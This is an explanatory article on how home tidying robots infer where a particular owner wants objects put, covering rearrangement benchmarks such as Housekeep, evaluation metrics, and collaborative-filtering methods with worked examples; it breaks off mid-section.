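# How Home Robots Learn Where a Particular Person Wants Things Put

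## What a tidying robot has to learn about its owner

A tidying robot finds objects lying out of place in a home and puts them away. For each object it must choose a receptacle, which is any place an object can go, such as a shelf, a drawer, a bin or the top of a dresser. People disagree about where things belong. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mugs, which one person may want by the kettle and another in a cabinet. The robot therefore has to learn the pattern behind its owner's placements, which researchers call a user preference.

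### Moving an object and choosing its place

A robot putting away a sock has to work out which drawer it belongs in. It also has to reach the sock, grip it and let go of it at the right spot, which is a fairly separate problem. *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, a page by the American humanoid robot maker Figure, explains that this physical part is hard in a living room because objects lie scattered unpredictably, furniture leaves narrow paths, and many actions need both hands.

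Quick progress in walking and gripping reveals little about whether a robot can learn where its owner wants things put. In September 2026 Figure reported a test of Helix 2.5, the neural network that controls its robot, in 30 homes the robot had never entered. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes the living-room task: collect scattered objects, including toys, and put them in a basket. Levi's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»*, reports that 237 of 420 attempts (56%) succeeded across this chore and two others, folding towels and making beds, with partly finished jobs counted as failures. These are the company's own figures, without independent peer review. Even at face value, the living-room results measure walking and gripping. The toys always went in a basket, so the robot never had to find out where a particular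 family keeps them. What follows is about where objects should go, and mostly assumes the robot can walk and grip.

### A goal that nobody has written down

The general problem is called rearrangement. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) defines it as bringing a physical environment into a specified goal state. That state can be specified by the position and orientation of each object, by images, by a description in language, or by letting the robot experience the room as it should be. *Visual Room Rearrangement* (2021) is a set of 6,000 tasks in a simulated home where the robot has to return a changed room to a given goal configuration. The tasks demand a lot of perception and memory, but there is no doubt about what the finished room should look like.

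A real home rarely comes with such a goal, so the robot has to infer one before it can tidy. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on simulated and physical robots, notes that the general formulation leaves open how to specify the goal state. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, observe that household habits develop over time, sometimes through conflict, without anyone writing them down.

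It also needs a format for the goal. An arrangement is a list of which object sits in which receptacle, and Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, write it as a set of pairs,

$$\mathcal{A} = \{(x, s)\},$$

where $x$ is an object and $s$ the surface that holds it. A very small kitchen might be {(mug, cabinet), (tea, top shelf)}. The notation drops a lot, such as whether the mug stands at the front or hides behind the plates. Fashae and colleagues add an exact position on the receptacle, but many systems do without one.

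Even in this crude form, 10 objects and 4 receptacles allow $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, arrangements, and the owner would probably accept only a few of them. Some objects may not belong anywhere in the area, like a hammer in a bathroom cabinet. Deciding to leave such an object unplaced is called abstention.

### What the robot has to go on

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) calls it tedious and impractical for an owner to name a place for every object. The list would also never be finished, because new things keep coming into the house.

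The obvious substitute is past arrangements, which are earlier examples of how this user placed objects. They can range from several full cupboards to four or five single placements. The robot can also look at the objects already in place when it starts. For example, if the pasta is on the second shelf, the rice might go there too. Neither source is fully reliable. Collin and Ayub point out that old examples may not match the current state of the room, that a sparsely filled room gives the robot little information, and that some objects may already be in the wrong place.

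The user can also tell the robot where to put things. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave a humanoid robot in an unfamiliar kitchen the instruction to clean up the coffee bags and "put them in the middle". The robot gathered them on the kitchen island. That seems a sensible reading, but the words alone don't specify the island or where the coffee should go next week.

Finally, a robot can learn from other people's preferences. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, crowdsourced data from over 1,200 users and used it to predict how a person would sort toys into boxes and groceries onto shelves. In one illustration, their robot puts the coffee on the same shelf as the tea, and the rice next to the pasta. This method requires collecting data first, which Wu and colleagues count as a serious expense.

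A robot might learn more about someone's belongings than where to put them. *EgoAsk* (2026), a paper on teaching household robots about personal objects, also includes who owns an object and what emotional value it has. For example, it may be inappropriate for a robot to touch a diary even if it has learned which shelf the diary belongs on.

### Four garments and two rules

A robot can learn less from a few examples than one might expect. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one person puts a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. All four placements fit a natural guess, that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. This guess is a sorting rule, a general statement that maps a kind of object to a receptacle.

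They also fit a different rule: dark shirts in the closet, everything else in the drawer.

Now the robot picks up a pair of black socks. If the owner sorts by light and dark, the socks go in the closet. If the owner keeps only dark shirts in the closet, the socks go in the drawer. The examples cover light shirts, light socks and dark shirts, but not dark socks, the one combination for which the two rules give different answers. The language model that Wu and colleagues use sorts by light and dark, as most people probably would, but the owner may have had the other rule in mind.

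A fifth example, black socks in the closet, would eliminate the dark-shirts rule. It would not eliminate "yellow and white things in the drawer, the rest in the closet", which fits all five placements but sends a beige shirt to the closet, whereas the light-and-dark rule would put it in the drawer. However many examples the owner gives, more than one rule will fit them. Four new garments can be placed in two receptacles in $2^4 = 16$ ways, and the original examples contradict none of them. To choose among these, a robot needs some assumption about what people's preferences tend to look like. Methods differ largely in whether they get that assumption from text, from how other people arrange their shelves, or from further questions to the owner.

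Researchers call the garments in the examples seen objects and the black socks an unseen object. A method can place seen objects correctly just by memorizing the examples, so testing whether it can generalize requires unseen objects.

The owner may also have no strict rule. Ramachandruni and Chernova describe a user who puts a jar of peanut butter on different shelves at different times, though the user ultimately prefers it next to the bread, with the other sandwich things. This is a flexible preference, meaning that the person accepts more than one place for an object. A robot cannot learn this from a single example of the jar on one shelf, and if it is given examples on two shelves, a method that allows only one place per object will treat them as contradictory.

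### Language models and embeddings

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. To use one for tidying, a researcher writes a prompt containing the objects, the receptacles and the owner's examples, and reads the continuation as a list of placements. The model needs no training on this owner because the examples are in the prompt. It has also learned a lot of common sense from its training text, for instance that socks usually go in drawers. This knowledge helps with typical owners but can lead to wrong placements for others. Vision-language models work similarly but accept images as well as text.

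An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a thing, built so that similar things get similar lists. A robot can then put an unseen object wherever the nearest seen object went. Wu and colleagues test this method as a comparison. Which object is nearest depends on the scale of each number. Suppose a toy embedding has two numbers, one for darkness and one for being a sock. Black socks are (1, 1), white socks (0, 1) and a black shirt (1, 0). The black socks are at distance 1 from both, as in the four-garment puzzle. Doubling every darkness value makes the black shirt nearer, so the black socks go in the closet. Doubling the sock values instead makes the white socks nearer, so the black socks join them in the drawer. Real embeddings have many more numbers, which are set by training. Collin and Ayub learn theirs from a single user's arrangements in a single environment. Other methods also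 describe the person with a short list of learned numbers, called a user vector, that stands for that user's preferences.

### Counting correct placements

The usual score is placement accuracy, the fraction of objects that the robot puts in the receptacle given by a reference arrangement:

$$\text{placement accuracy} = \frac{\text{objects in the correct receptacle}}{\text{all objects to place}}.$$

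Wu and colleagues continue their example with four new garments. The last column below shows their language model's answers based only on common sense, without any examples from the owner.

| New garment | Light/dark rule | Dark-shirts rule | Common sense alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black socks | closet | drawer | drawer |
| White shirt | drawer | drawer | closet |
| Navy socks | closet | drawer | drawer |
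| Beige shirt | drawer | drawer | closet |

Suppose the owner sorts by light and dark. A robot that sorts the same way scores 100%. One that follows the dark-shirts rule gets both shirts right and both pairs of socks wrong, so it scores 50%. One that follows common sense, with socks in the drawer and shirts in the closet, scores 0%, although that is an ordinary way to keep clothes. If the owner instead follows the dark-shirts rule, the common-sense robot's score rises to 50% and the light/dark robot's falls to 50%, though neither robot has changed where it puts anything.

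Wu and colleagues found that common sense alone was enough to place 45.6% of unseen objects correctly across the 96 test scenarios in their benchmark. Each scenario has two to five receptacles, so blind guessing would get between 20% and 50%, depending on the scenario. The 45.6% looks low by comparison, but it would likely be higher in a sample of ordinary homes, because the researchers built the benchmark to contain many different ways of sorting.

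They also checked their reference answers with 40 people from their own institutions, who saw the example placements and chose which of two proposed arrangements fitted those examples better. Their choices agreed with the benchmark 82.2% of the time, or 95.4% if "equally good" counts as agreement, so outright disagreement was rare. These people were judging somebody else's examples, though, and would not have to live with the result.

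Ramachandruni and Chernova use an arrangement that the user actually made as the reference. This is closer to what matters, but it can count acceptable placements as errors when the owner's preferences are flexible. If the owner happened to put the peanut butter on the lower shelf, placing it on the upper shelf counts as an error even if the owner would have been happy with it there. The outside raters in their study tolerated most variations in placement.

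Placement accuracy also gives partial credit, which other tests don't. A robot that puts 14 of 15 toys in the basket scores 93% for accuracy but fails under Figure's all-or-nothing count.

### One standard for every home

Researchers have good reasons to use one reference arrangement for everybody. If every laboratory tests its robot on a different person's cupboards, nobody can compare the results. Batra and colleagues argue that a standard task can also focus the development of new techniques and produce trained models that transfer to other settings. For tidying, a standard task needs one definition of correct placement for every household. *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) bases such a definition on a dataset of people's preferences about where objects go in tidy and untidy houses, and a robot can follow it without explicit instructions.

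A shared definition of where things belong works poorly for people whose habits differ from it. Wu and colleagues imagine three people: one keeps shirts in a dresser drawer, one on shelves, and one hanging in a closet. Any single place for shirts suits at most one of them, so even a robot that has learned the shared definition perfectly will misplace every shirt in at least two of the three homes. More data does not fix this if the robot still learns only one place for shirts.

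Shirts may be an unusually hard case. Fashae and colleagues note that many basic safety and social norms vary much less, such as keeping cleaning chemicals away from food or putting heavy objects on stable surfaces. A robot should not need each owner to demonstrate these. At the other extreme, Collin and Ayub describe a person who is likely to forget objects that are out of sight and so keeps them in view. By most shared standards that person's worktop is cluttered, but a robot that cleared it would hide things its owner was trying to remember.

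## One shared answer for every home: the Housekeep benchmark

*Housekeep* applies one definition of tidy to every home. Its researchers asked several hundred strangers where household objects belong, kept the answers that a majority gave, and built a simulated test around them. A robot starts in a house with a few things out of place. It has to find them without being told which ones they are, and carry each to a receptacle that the majority chose.

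### Ten votes on every object and room

The researchers recruited 372 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each annotator saw an object, such as a salt shaker, and a room, such as a kitchen, and sorted all the receptacles in that room into three bins. "Misplaced" meant places where the object is found before someone tidies, "correct" meant places where it is found afterwards, and "implausible" meant places where it is hardly ever found. Annotators also ranked the receptacles within the first two bins. The 268 kinds of object and 17 kinds of room made 4,556 pairs, and the researchers collected ten judgements of each, which took the annotators 1,633 hours in total.

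Let $c_{or}$ be the fraction of annotators who put receptacle $r$ in the correct bin for object $o$. The placement counts as correct if

$$c_{or} > 0.5,$$

which with ten votes means at least six. Each vote is about a receptacle in a particular kind of room, so a kitchen counter and a bathroom counter are separate cases. An object can also have many correct places. For about 70% of objects, fewer than 20 of the 128 combinations of room and receptacle won a majority, but that still leaves a robot plenty of choice. This makes the standard more tolerant than a rule that all shirts go in the drawer.

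The instructions asked where an object is likely to be stored in a clean house, which is a question about houses in general. Someone who keeps cereal on top of the fridge could reasonably put the cabinet in the correct bin. The votes therefore mix people's own habits with their guesses about everybody else's. They may be fine as a shared standard, but they are a weaker record of personal preferences than the researchers' term "human preferences dataset" suggests.

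To measure how far the annotators agreed, the researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that random voting would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P$ is how often two annotators agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If people used the three bins equally often, $P_e$ would be 1/3, so annotators who agreed 60% of the time would get a kappa of 0.4. On the commonly used scale, 0.4 is the top of "fair" and 0.6 is the top of "moderate". About 90% of the data showed fair to moderate agreement. The researchers call this a high-quality source of ground truth. That seems generous, because they calculated kappa from only the eight annotations out of ten that agreed best.

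### How the simulator keeps score

Each test episode contains 7 to 10 objects, of which 3 to 5 start in the wrong place. The robot is a simulated Fetch, a wheeled machine with one arm. The benchmark deliberately makes gripping easy, so the robot picks up an object by pointing at it from within 1.5 metres and places it by pointing at a receptacle. Searching the house and judging where things go remain difficult.

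The main score is object success. If $\Phi(o)$ is the receptacle where object $o$ ends up, then

$$\text{object success} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}_{mi}|}\sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}_{mi}} \mathbb{1}\left[c_{o,\Phi(o)} > 0.5\right],$$

where $\mathcal{O}_{mi}$ contains every object that started out misplaced or that the robot picked up, and the bracket is worth 1 if the majority approved of the final place and 0 otherwise. This is close to placement accuracy, except that several receptacles can be right. A softer score replaces the bracket with $c_{o,\Phi(o)}$ itself, the share of annotators who approved. The strictest score, episode success, is 1 only if every object in the episode ends up somewhere correct.

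Suppose a robot moves three misplaced objects to places that got nine, six and four votes. Object success is 2/3, the soft score is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 = 0.63, and episode success is 0. Object success counts the places with six and nine votes equally, but another score, rearrange quality, uses the annotators' rankings to separate better places from acceptable ones.

None of these scores depends on who lives in the house. If the drawer and the closet each had majority approval for shirts, a robot could move all the owner's shirts from the closet to the drawer and still keep full object success. It would lose points only on a separate measure of unnecessary picking and placing.

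### Guessing the vote for a new object

The robot also needs a way to predict the vote for objects that are missing from its training data. The researchers split the prediction into two parts:

$$P(\text{receptacle, room} \mid \text{object}) = P(\text{room} \mid \text{object}) \times P(\text{receptacle} \mid \text{object, room}).$$

For a plate, the first factor should favour the kitchen over the bathroom, and the second should favour the cabinet over the stove.

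Both factors come from embeddings. RoBERTa, a small language model with 125 million parameters, converts a phrase such as "plate in kitchen" into a list of numbers. The researchers trained a small network to adjust these lists so that each pair of object and room ends up close to the receptacle that annotators ranked best for it, and a second network to match objects with rooms. When the robot finds something new, it looks for the rooms and receptacles whose lists are most similar. To decide whether the object needs moving at all, it checks whether the current receptacle scores above a threshold that the researchers tuned on separate episodes.

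Training used votes on 8 of 19 broad classes of object, including clothing, cutlery and packaged food. The final test used nine other classes, including fruit, toys, tools and crockery, as unseen objects. "Unseen" means absent from the training votes, since this benchmark has no individual user whose examples the robot could see.

The researchers scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is higher when the correct entries are nearer the top of the list. If an object has two correct receptacles and they are ranked first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, and the average is 0.83. A perfect list scores 1.

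The system had learned which furniture suits a new object but not much about which room to take it to. In these 2022 results, its ranking of receptacles within a given room scored 0.81 on both seen and unseen objects, against 0.46 for a random order. Its ranking of rooms scored 1.0 on seen objects but only 0.65 on unseen ones. A random order of rooms scored 0.59, because many rooms contain at least one acceptable receptacle.

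The researchers also tested RoBERTa without any training on the votes, by having it fill in the blank in sentences of the form "in this room, usually you put this object in ...". Its ranking of receptacles scored 0.42, slightly below random. Language models have grown much larger since then, so that score is probably a poor guide to how well a current one would do.

The full robot had a harder job because its mistakes in searching and in judging add up. The table shows object success with and without a perfect map for searching and a perfect ranking for judging. The map lists every object and receptacle in advance, and the ranking comes directly from the annotators' votes.

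| Ranking of places | Knowledge of the house | Seen objects | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Perfect map | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perfect | Robot explores | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Language model | Perfect map | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Language model | Robot explores | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Judging where objects belonged was a bigger obstacle than exploring the house. A robot that had to explore but could consult the votes got 65% of unseen objects right, while one that had a perfect map but relied on its own judgement got only 32%. Even these numbers somewhat overstate the robot's ability, since the simulator told it what each object was and which room it was in. It is also unclear whether the last column tests new houses as well as new objects, because the paper describes those episodes as set in training houses in one place and in unseen environments in another.

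The full system tidied the whole house in only 1% of episodes. Errors compound, so a robot with a 44% chance of getting each of four objects right gets all four right about $0.44^4$, or 4%, of the time. In about a quarter of the episodes in one test house, the robot explored and came across all the misplaced objects but moved nothing, because it did not recognise them as misplaced. In other episodes it moved objects that were already in the right place.

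### Default positions and logical goals

*TIDEE* (Sarch, Fang and colleagues, 2022) takes its shared definition from the designers of a simulator, AI2THOR, rather than from a vote. Every object in AI2THOR's rooms comes in a default position. The researchers dropped objects at random or pushed them, then trained a detector to tell default positions from disturbed ones. The detector uses the camera image and sentences about an object's neighbours, such as "The alarm clock is on the sofa." A second network then compares the object with remembered training rooms and with the current room, and predicts what kind of receptacle it belongs on.

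An object may have several plausible places, so Sarch and colleagues asked human raters to compare pairs of placements. The raters preferred TIDEE's choice only 54.3% of the time over that of a much simpler method, which always picks the most common receptacle for that kind of object. They preferred TIDEE's placements to the designers' own 34% of the time, where 50% would have meant that they found the two equally good.

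TIDEE can also take correction. Its detector gave three alarm clocks on desks an 8% to 12% probability of being out of place. The researchers then trained it briefly on the sentence "alarm clock is supported by desk", labelled as out of place, and the probabilities rose to between 62% and 76%. An owner could therefore start from the shared standard and override parts of it. But the researchers checked the same pair that the sentence named, so the test does not show that the robot can infer an owner's sorting rule from one complaint.

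Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2021), in *BEHAVIOR*, wrote the goals of 100 household activities as logical conditions that a computer can check. For picking up toys, one possible goal is

$$\forall t \in \text{toys}: \ \text{inside}(t, \text{box}).$$

If the goal is to have all the toys in the box, their order doesn't matter. A goal for packing lunches requires each basket to be on the counter and contain a hamburger, an apple and some water. Freelancers in the United States used a visual tool to write two of these definitions for each activity, and *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) later extended the approach to 1,000 activities.

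Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the right definition can differ by time, place or person, and their language can express any number of versions, such as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer. But somebody still has to write each owner's rules, and the benchmark does not require the robot to discover them.

### Who chose the sink

Robots have since applied shared standards in real homes. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Given "clean the bedroom", the model first produces a smaller step in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then the movements for it. The paper reports that 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks, such as other kinds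 of robot and the web. The rest came from about 400 hours of mobile robots working in homes.

The tests took place in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robot had to put dishes in the sink, put an item in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed. In the dishes task, it earned one point for each of four items it picked up and another for each one it put in the sink. The researchers chose the sink in both the instruction and the scoring, and no points depended on whether the residents kept their things that way.

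In a further test, the robot had to find a named object among several and put it in a drawer. The objects included kinds that its training had not covered, such as a funnel and safety goggles. Physical Intelligence reports a success rate of 94%, which shows that the robot can generalise to new objects and new kitchens. This looks far better than any result in the Housekeep table, but the instruction named the drawer, so the robot did not have to work out where the objects belonged.

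With a vaguer command, the model has to choose the next step. It learned which steps are suitable largely from people who labelled the training data and supervisors who talked robots through chores. The company's own page gives the place for clothes and shoes as "ideally in the laundry hamper or closet, not on the bed". Most households would probably agree, but that doesn't settle which closet to use or whether yesterday's jumper counts as laundry. The researchers note that the model handles only relatively simple prompts, and suggest that more varied annotations could incorporate more complex preferences.

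Later work has not necessarily addressed this question. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence presented π\*0.6, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to raise success rates and throughput. Figure's living-room test, which came later, also fixed the destination in advance.

### What a majority can settle

Even sensible shared standards can conflict, because each rests on its own assumption. The Housekeep annotators had to assume that every plate was clean, so the sink was an unlikely place for one. In Physical Intelligence's test, dishes go in the sink. A robot has to determine which assumption applies before it picks up a plate.

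Still, a shared standard lets laboratories compare their robots, and it also lets a robot start work on its first day in a house, before the owner has shown it anything. It saves owners time too, because the annotators do their work once and each new owner doesn't have to give examples.

People also agree about much of tidying. Hardly anyone wants dinner plates left on the sofa, and a robot can know they don't belong there without knowing which cupboard they go in. The Housekeep annotators agreed comparatively well about sports equipment, tools and stationery, which tend to have specific places such as a garage or an office desk. They agreed less about fruit, medicines and packaged food. The researchers attribute this to differences in where people like to keep these things. Packaged food, for instance, may go in a cabinet, on a shelf, on the counter or in the fridge.

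The six-vote rule handles such objects badly. Suppose ten people each accept exactly one place for a packet of biscuits, and four choose the cabinet, three the shelf and three the counter. No place reaches six votes, so unless another room in the house supplies a correct place, the software that generates episodes leaves the biscuits out. If all ten people would accept any of the three places, each place gets ten votes and the biscuits stay in. The rule therefore keeps objects that people agree or are flexible about, and tends to drop those for which they have firm but differing preferences. Annotators were told that the study was collecting data "to capture the diversity in preferences", but the benchmark discards a good part of that diversity.

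Annotators still disagree a good deal. A robot with a perfect map and access to their votes scores 1.00 on object success but only 0.64 to 0.65 on the soft score. On average, about 35% of annotators did not approve of a placement that the benchmark counts as correct. Some were probably careless or read the question differently, and others presumably keep their things elsewhere. Research on collaborative filtering has found that averaging people's ratings, instead of counting a majority, causes similar problems.

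Object success treats a ten-to-nothing vote and a six-to-four vote alike, because both clear the pass mark. But a ten-to-nothing vote is a good reason for the robot to put the object away without asking, while a six-to-four vote suggests that it should find out what this owner does.

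## Predicting one person's shelves from other people's: collaborative filtering

When people are split six to four on where an item goes, the rest of the owner's cupboard might help a robot predict which place the owner prefers. Suppose most people who keep the coffee next to the tea also keep the sugar there. If a new owner has coffee next to tea, the sugar probably belongs there too. Collaborative filtering uses many people's habits in this way to predict preferences that one person hasn't revealed. Netflix and Amazon use it to recommend films and products, and Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues adapted it to tidying in *Robot, Organize my Shelves!*

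### Rating pairs of objects

Customers can all rate the same film, but "the second shelf" is a different place in a kitchen with three shelves than in one with six and a drawer. The researchers therefore used ratings of pairs of objects. A rating of 1 means that the user wants the two objects in the same receptacle, and 0 means that the user wants them apart. A rating for coffee and tea means the same thing in any kitchen, so a robot can use one person's rating in another person's home.

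However, ratings of pairs don't specify where a group should go. A robot that knows only that the milk goes with the butter can't work out that both need the fridge. If the butter is already in the fridge, the robot can put the milk there too, but in an empty kitchen the ratings give it no reason to prefer one receptacle to another. The method therefore suits a row of similar shelves better than a whole kitchen.

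In *Learning User's Preferred Household Organization via Collaborative Filtering Methods*, Brawner and Littman predicted which drawer, cabinet or fridge each of 111 kitchen items belonged in. When a new user had given no answers, their pure collaborative filters did no better than random guessing, but a version that also used the type of each location still placed a significant share of the items correctly.

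### Four terms in one prediction

The ratings form a table with a row for each pair and a column for each user. Most cells are empty, because even 26 toys make 26 × 25 / 2 = 325 pairs, and few people would answer that many questions. For pair $i$ and user $j$, the system fills an empty cell with

$$\hat r_{ij} = \mu + b_i + b_j + s_i \cdot t_j.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all known ratings. The pair's bias $b_i$ is positive for pairs that people tend to keep together, such as salt and pepper, and negative for pairs like sugar and tuna. The user's bias $b_j$ is positive for someone who puts a lot of things together and negative for someone who spreads them out.

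With only these three terms, every user would get the same ranking of pairs, from most to least likely to share a shelf. The last term allows for differences in taste. Both $s_i$ and the user vector $t_j$ are short lists of numbers, three each in the researchers' experiments. The dot means that the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The term is large when the pair has the properties that this user groups things by.

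In this example with invented values, each list has only two numbers. The first stands for how often people use two objects together, and the second for how alike they look. The pair coffee and sugar has the list $s_i = (0.6, -0.2)$. Ana groups things by use, so her list is $(0.5, 0.1)$. Ben prefers to keep things that look alike together, so his is $(-0.4, 0.3)$.

| Term (invented numbers) | Ana | Ben |
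|---|---|---|
| Average rating, $\mu$ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bias of the pair, $b_i$ | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Bias of the user, $b_j$ | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Personal taste, $s_i \cdot t_j$ | +0.28 | −0.30 |
| Predicted rating | 0.73 | 0.25 |

The robot would keep the coffee and sugar together for Ana and apart for Ben. Without the last term, the predictions would be 0.45 for Ana and 0.55 for Ben, and the robot would do the opposite in both homes.

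A computer finds all these numbers at once by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{known ratings}} \left[ e_{ij}^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(b_i^2 + b_j^2 + \lVert s_i \rVert^2 + \lVert t_j \rVert^2\right) \right],$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the difference between the actual rating and the predicted one. The part with $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 0.01, penalises large numbers. Otherwise a pair that only one person had rated could get extreme values that fit that one answer perfectly and everybody else badly. Nobody tells the program what the numbers in the lists should mean. Abdo and colleagues suggest that they may pick up differences such as grouping by shape or by function, but they only have to reproduce the ratings, so some may not correspond to anything people have a name for.

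### Getting to know a new owner

The system can keep what it has learned from earlier users about the pairs. For a new owner, it needs to learn only $b_j$ and the three numbers in $t_j$, so a modest number of ratings can be enough.

The robot can get these ratings by looking at the shelves. It rates a pair of objects 1 if they share a shelf and 0 if they don't. Fifteen objects give 105 ratings this way, without the robot asking the owner anything. But the robot records a 0 for rice and pasta even if the owner separated them only because the pasta shelf was full, so it can mistake an owner with flexible preferences for a strict one.

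The robot can also ask the owner about particular pairs. The researchers implemented this with a simple text interface, long before other systems put such questions in natural language. If salt-and-pepper and salt-and-spices have almost the same list $s_i$, the answer about one largely predicts the answer about the other, so asking about both adds little. To choose $P$ questions, the robot therefore uses k-means, a standard method, to divide the lists into $P$ clusters of similar pairs, and takes one pair at random from each cluster. The choice doesn't depend on what the owner has already answered, so the robot doesn't follow up on a surprising reply.

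### Objects missing from the survey

Collaborative filtering can't make predictions about an object if nobody has rated any pair that includes it. For such objects, the researchers used the category trees of online shops and similar websites. Robohub's *Watch this service robot predict your organizing preferences* (2016) gives the example of cake mix and flour, which shops tend to list together under baking.

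The similarity of two objects in a tree is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{depth of their lowest shared category}}{\text{average depth of the two objects}}.$$

In the researchers' grocery tree, canned foods are one level below the top, canned tuna is two levels below, and canned beans are three levels below because they also come under vegetables. The similarity between the tuna and the beans is 1/2.5, or 0.4. Salt and pepper are both three levels down and share a category at level two, so their similarity is 2/3, or 0.67.

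Used alone, a shop's tree would be another standard for every home. The system corrects it with the owner's own ratings. For a new object $o_*$ and a known object $o_k$, it predicts

$$r(o_*, o_k) = \rho_{*k} + \frac{\sum_l \rho_{*l}\,\bigl(r(o_l, o_k) - \rho_{lk}\bigr)}{\sum_l \rho_{*l}},$$

where each $o_l$ is an object whose rating with $o_k$ is known. The bracket measures how far that rating departs from the shop's tree, and objects more similar to the new one count for more. Suppose salt is new, and the tree gives both salt and pepper a similarity of 0 with coffee. This owner, in another invented example, has rated pepper with coffee at 0.8, perhaps because everything in daily use goes on one shelf. If pepper is the only similar object, salt with coffee also gets 0.8. The robot combines several trees, giving more weight to those that best predict ratings it already has.

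Abdo (2017), in *Learning to Solve Manipulation Tasks from Non-Expert Users in Human-Centered Environments*, tested three such trees without other users' ratings. After a person had given four answers, the trees could make predictions for fewer than 20% of the pairs. After 20 answers, they could do so for between 38% and 87%, depending on how similar two pairs had to be before the robot would use one to predict the other. Requiring less similarity let the robot cover more pairs, but it predicted them less well. Collaborative filtering made a prediction every time, since other people had rated these pairs. For a new object that isn't similar to anything in the trees, Abdo suggests asking the owner.

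### From ratings to shelves

The robot still has to turn the predicted ratings into an arrangement, and the ratings can conflict. Abdo and colleagues describe a user who wants pasta with rice and pasta with tomato sauce, but not rice with tomato sauce. Putting all three on one shelf leaves the rice with the sauce, which the user doesn't want. Moving the sauce to another shelf separates it from the pasta, and moving the rice instead separates the rice from the pasta. Each of these three arrangements goes against one rating, and every other arrangement goes against more.

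An arrangement therefore gets a score for how well it fits overall:

$$\Psi = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} (\hat r - f)^2,$$

where $f$ is 1 if the two objects share a shelf and 0 if they don't. A perfect fit scores 0. The three best arrangements of the pasta, rice and sauce all score −1, so the ratings give the robot no reason to choose between them.

Checking every arrangement would take too long, because 17 objects can go on six shelves in about 17 trillion ways. Spectral clustering is a faster approximation. It treats each object as a dot and joins every pair of dots with a line whose thickness is the pair's rating. It then tries to divide the dots into groups while cutting as little total thickness as possible. To do this, it turns the ratings into a matrix called the graph Laplacian and uses the matrix's eigenvectors to position the objects, so that strongly connected ones are close together.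 It then uses k-means again to find the groups. The eigenvalues help to decide how many shelves to use. For example, if the objects fall into four groups and every rating between groups is zero, exactly four eigenvalues are zero.

For one person who had sorted 17 groceries onto four shelves, the method recovered the same groups when Abdo gave it all the ratings implied by that arrangement. One shelf held baking ingredients, one held oil and seasonings, one held cereal, coffee and tea, and one held pasta, rice and mostly canned food. When a fifth shelf was available, the method left it empty. With only three shelves, it put the cereal, coffee and tea with the pasta, rice and canned food. With two, it put the baking ingredients on one shelf and everything else on the other.

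### Toys, then groceries

For the toy test, 15 people sorted 26 toys, including cars, books and action figures, into up to six boxes. The system then predicted which pairs each person had put together. The researchers measured this with the F-score, which combines precision (how many of the pairs predicted to be together really were) with recall (how many of the pairs that were together it found):

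$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

They calculated it for "apart" as well as "together". A plain percentage of correct answers would be misleading, because about 83% of pairs are apart when toys are spread evenly over five boxes, so a system that always answered "apart" would score quite well.

The system's F-score was about 0.98, but this is probably a poor measure of how well it would predict a new person's preferences. To get a larger table, the researchers made 50 partial copies of each person's ratings, each with a random 78 of the 325 pairs. That gave them 750 columns from 15 people. From their description, the other copies of the tested person's ratings seem to have stayed in the table. If so, the system could base its predictions on copies of that person's own ratings rather than on other people's.

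Even then, it reproduced a person's boxes exactly in only 80% of cases when it knew 300 of the 325 ratings. If each of the remaining 25 had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, they would all be right only about 60% of the time. The grouping step can make up for some of these errors, because one wrong rating for a toy car matters less if the other cars are all in the same box.

The grocery test was much larger. An online survey collected 37,597 ratings from 1,284 users, or about 29 each. Given 20 ratings from a person, the system predicted that person's other ratings with an F-score of 0.63. An average-user baseline, which predicts each pair's mean rating over all users, scored 0.45.

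The 20 answers were about randomly chosen pairs, so the 0.63 doesn't measure the benefit of choosing questions by cluster. A survey like this is also poorly suited to measuring that benefit, because the robot can't ask about a pair the person never rated.

The baseline's average error stayed near 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many answers the person gave, because the baseline doesn't use those answers.

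### Finishing somebody else's cupboard

In a more realistic test, Abdo asked 15 new people to arrange 17 groceries on up to six shelves, removed some of the objects, and had the system put them back. This tests generalisation to new people better than the toy experiment does, because the model was trained on the survey respondents' answers and its only information about these 15 people was what remained on their shelves.

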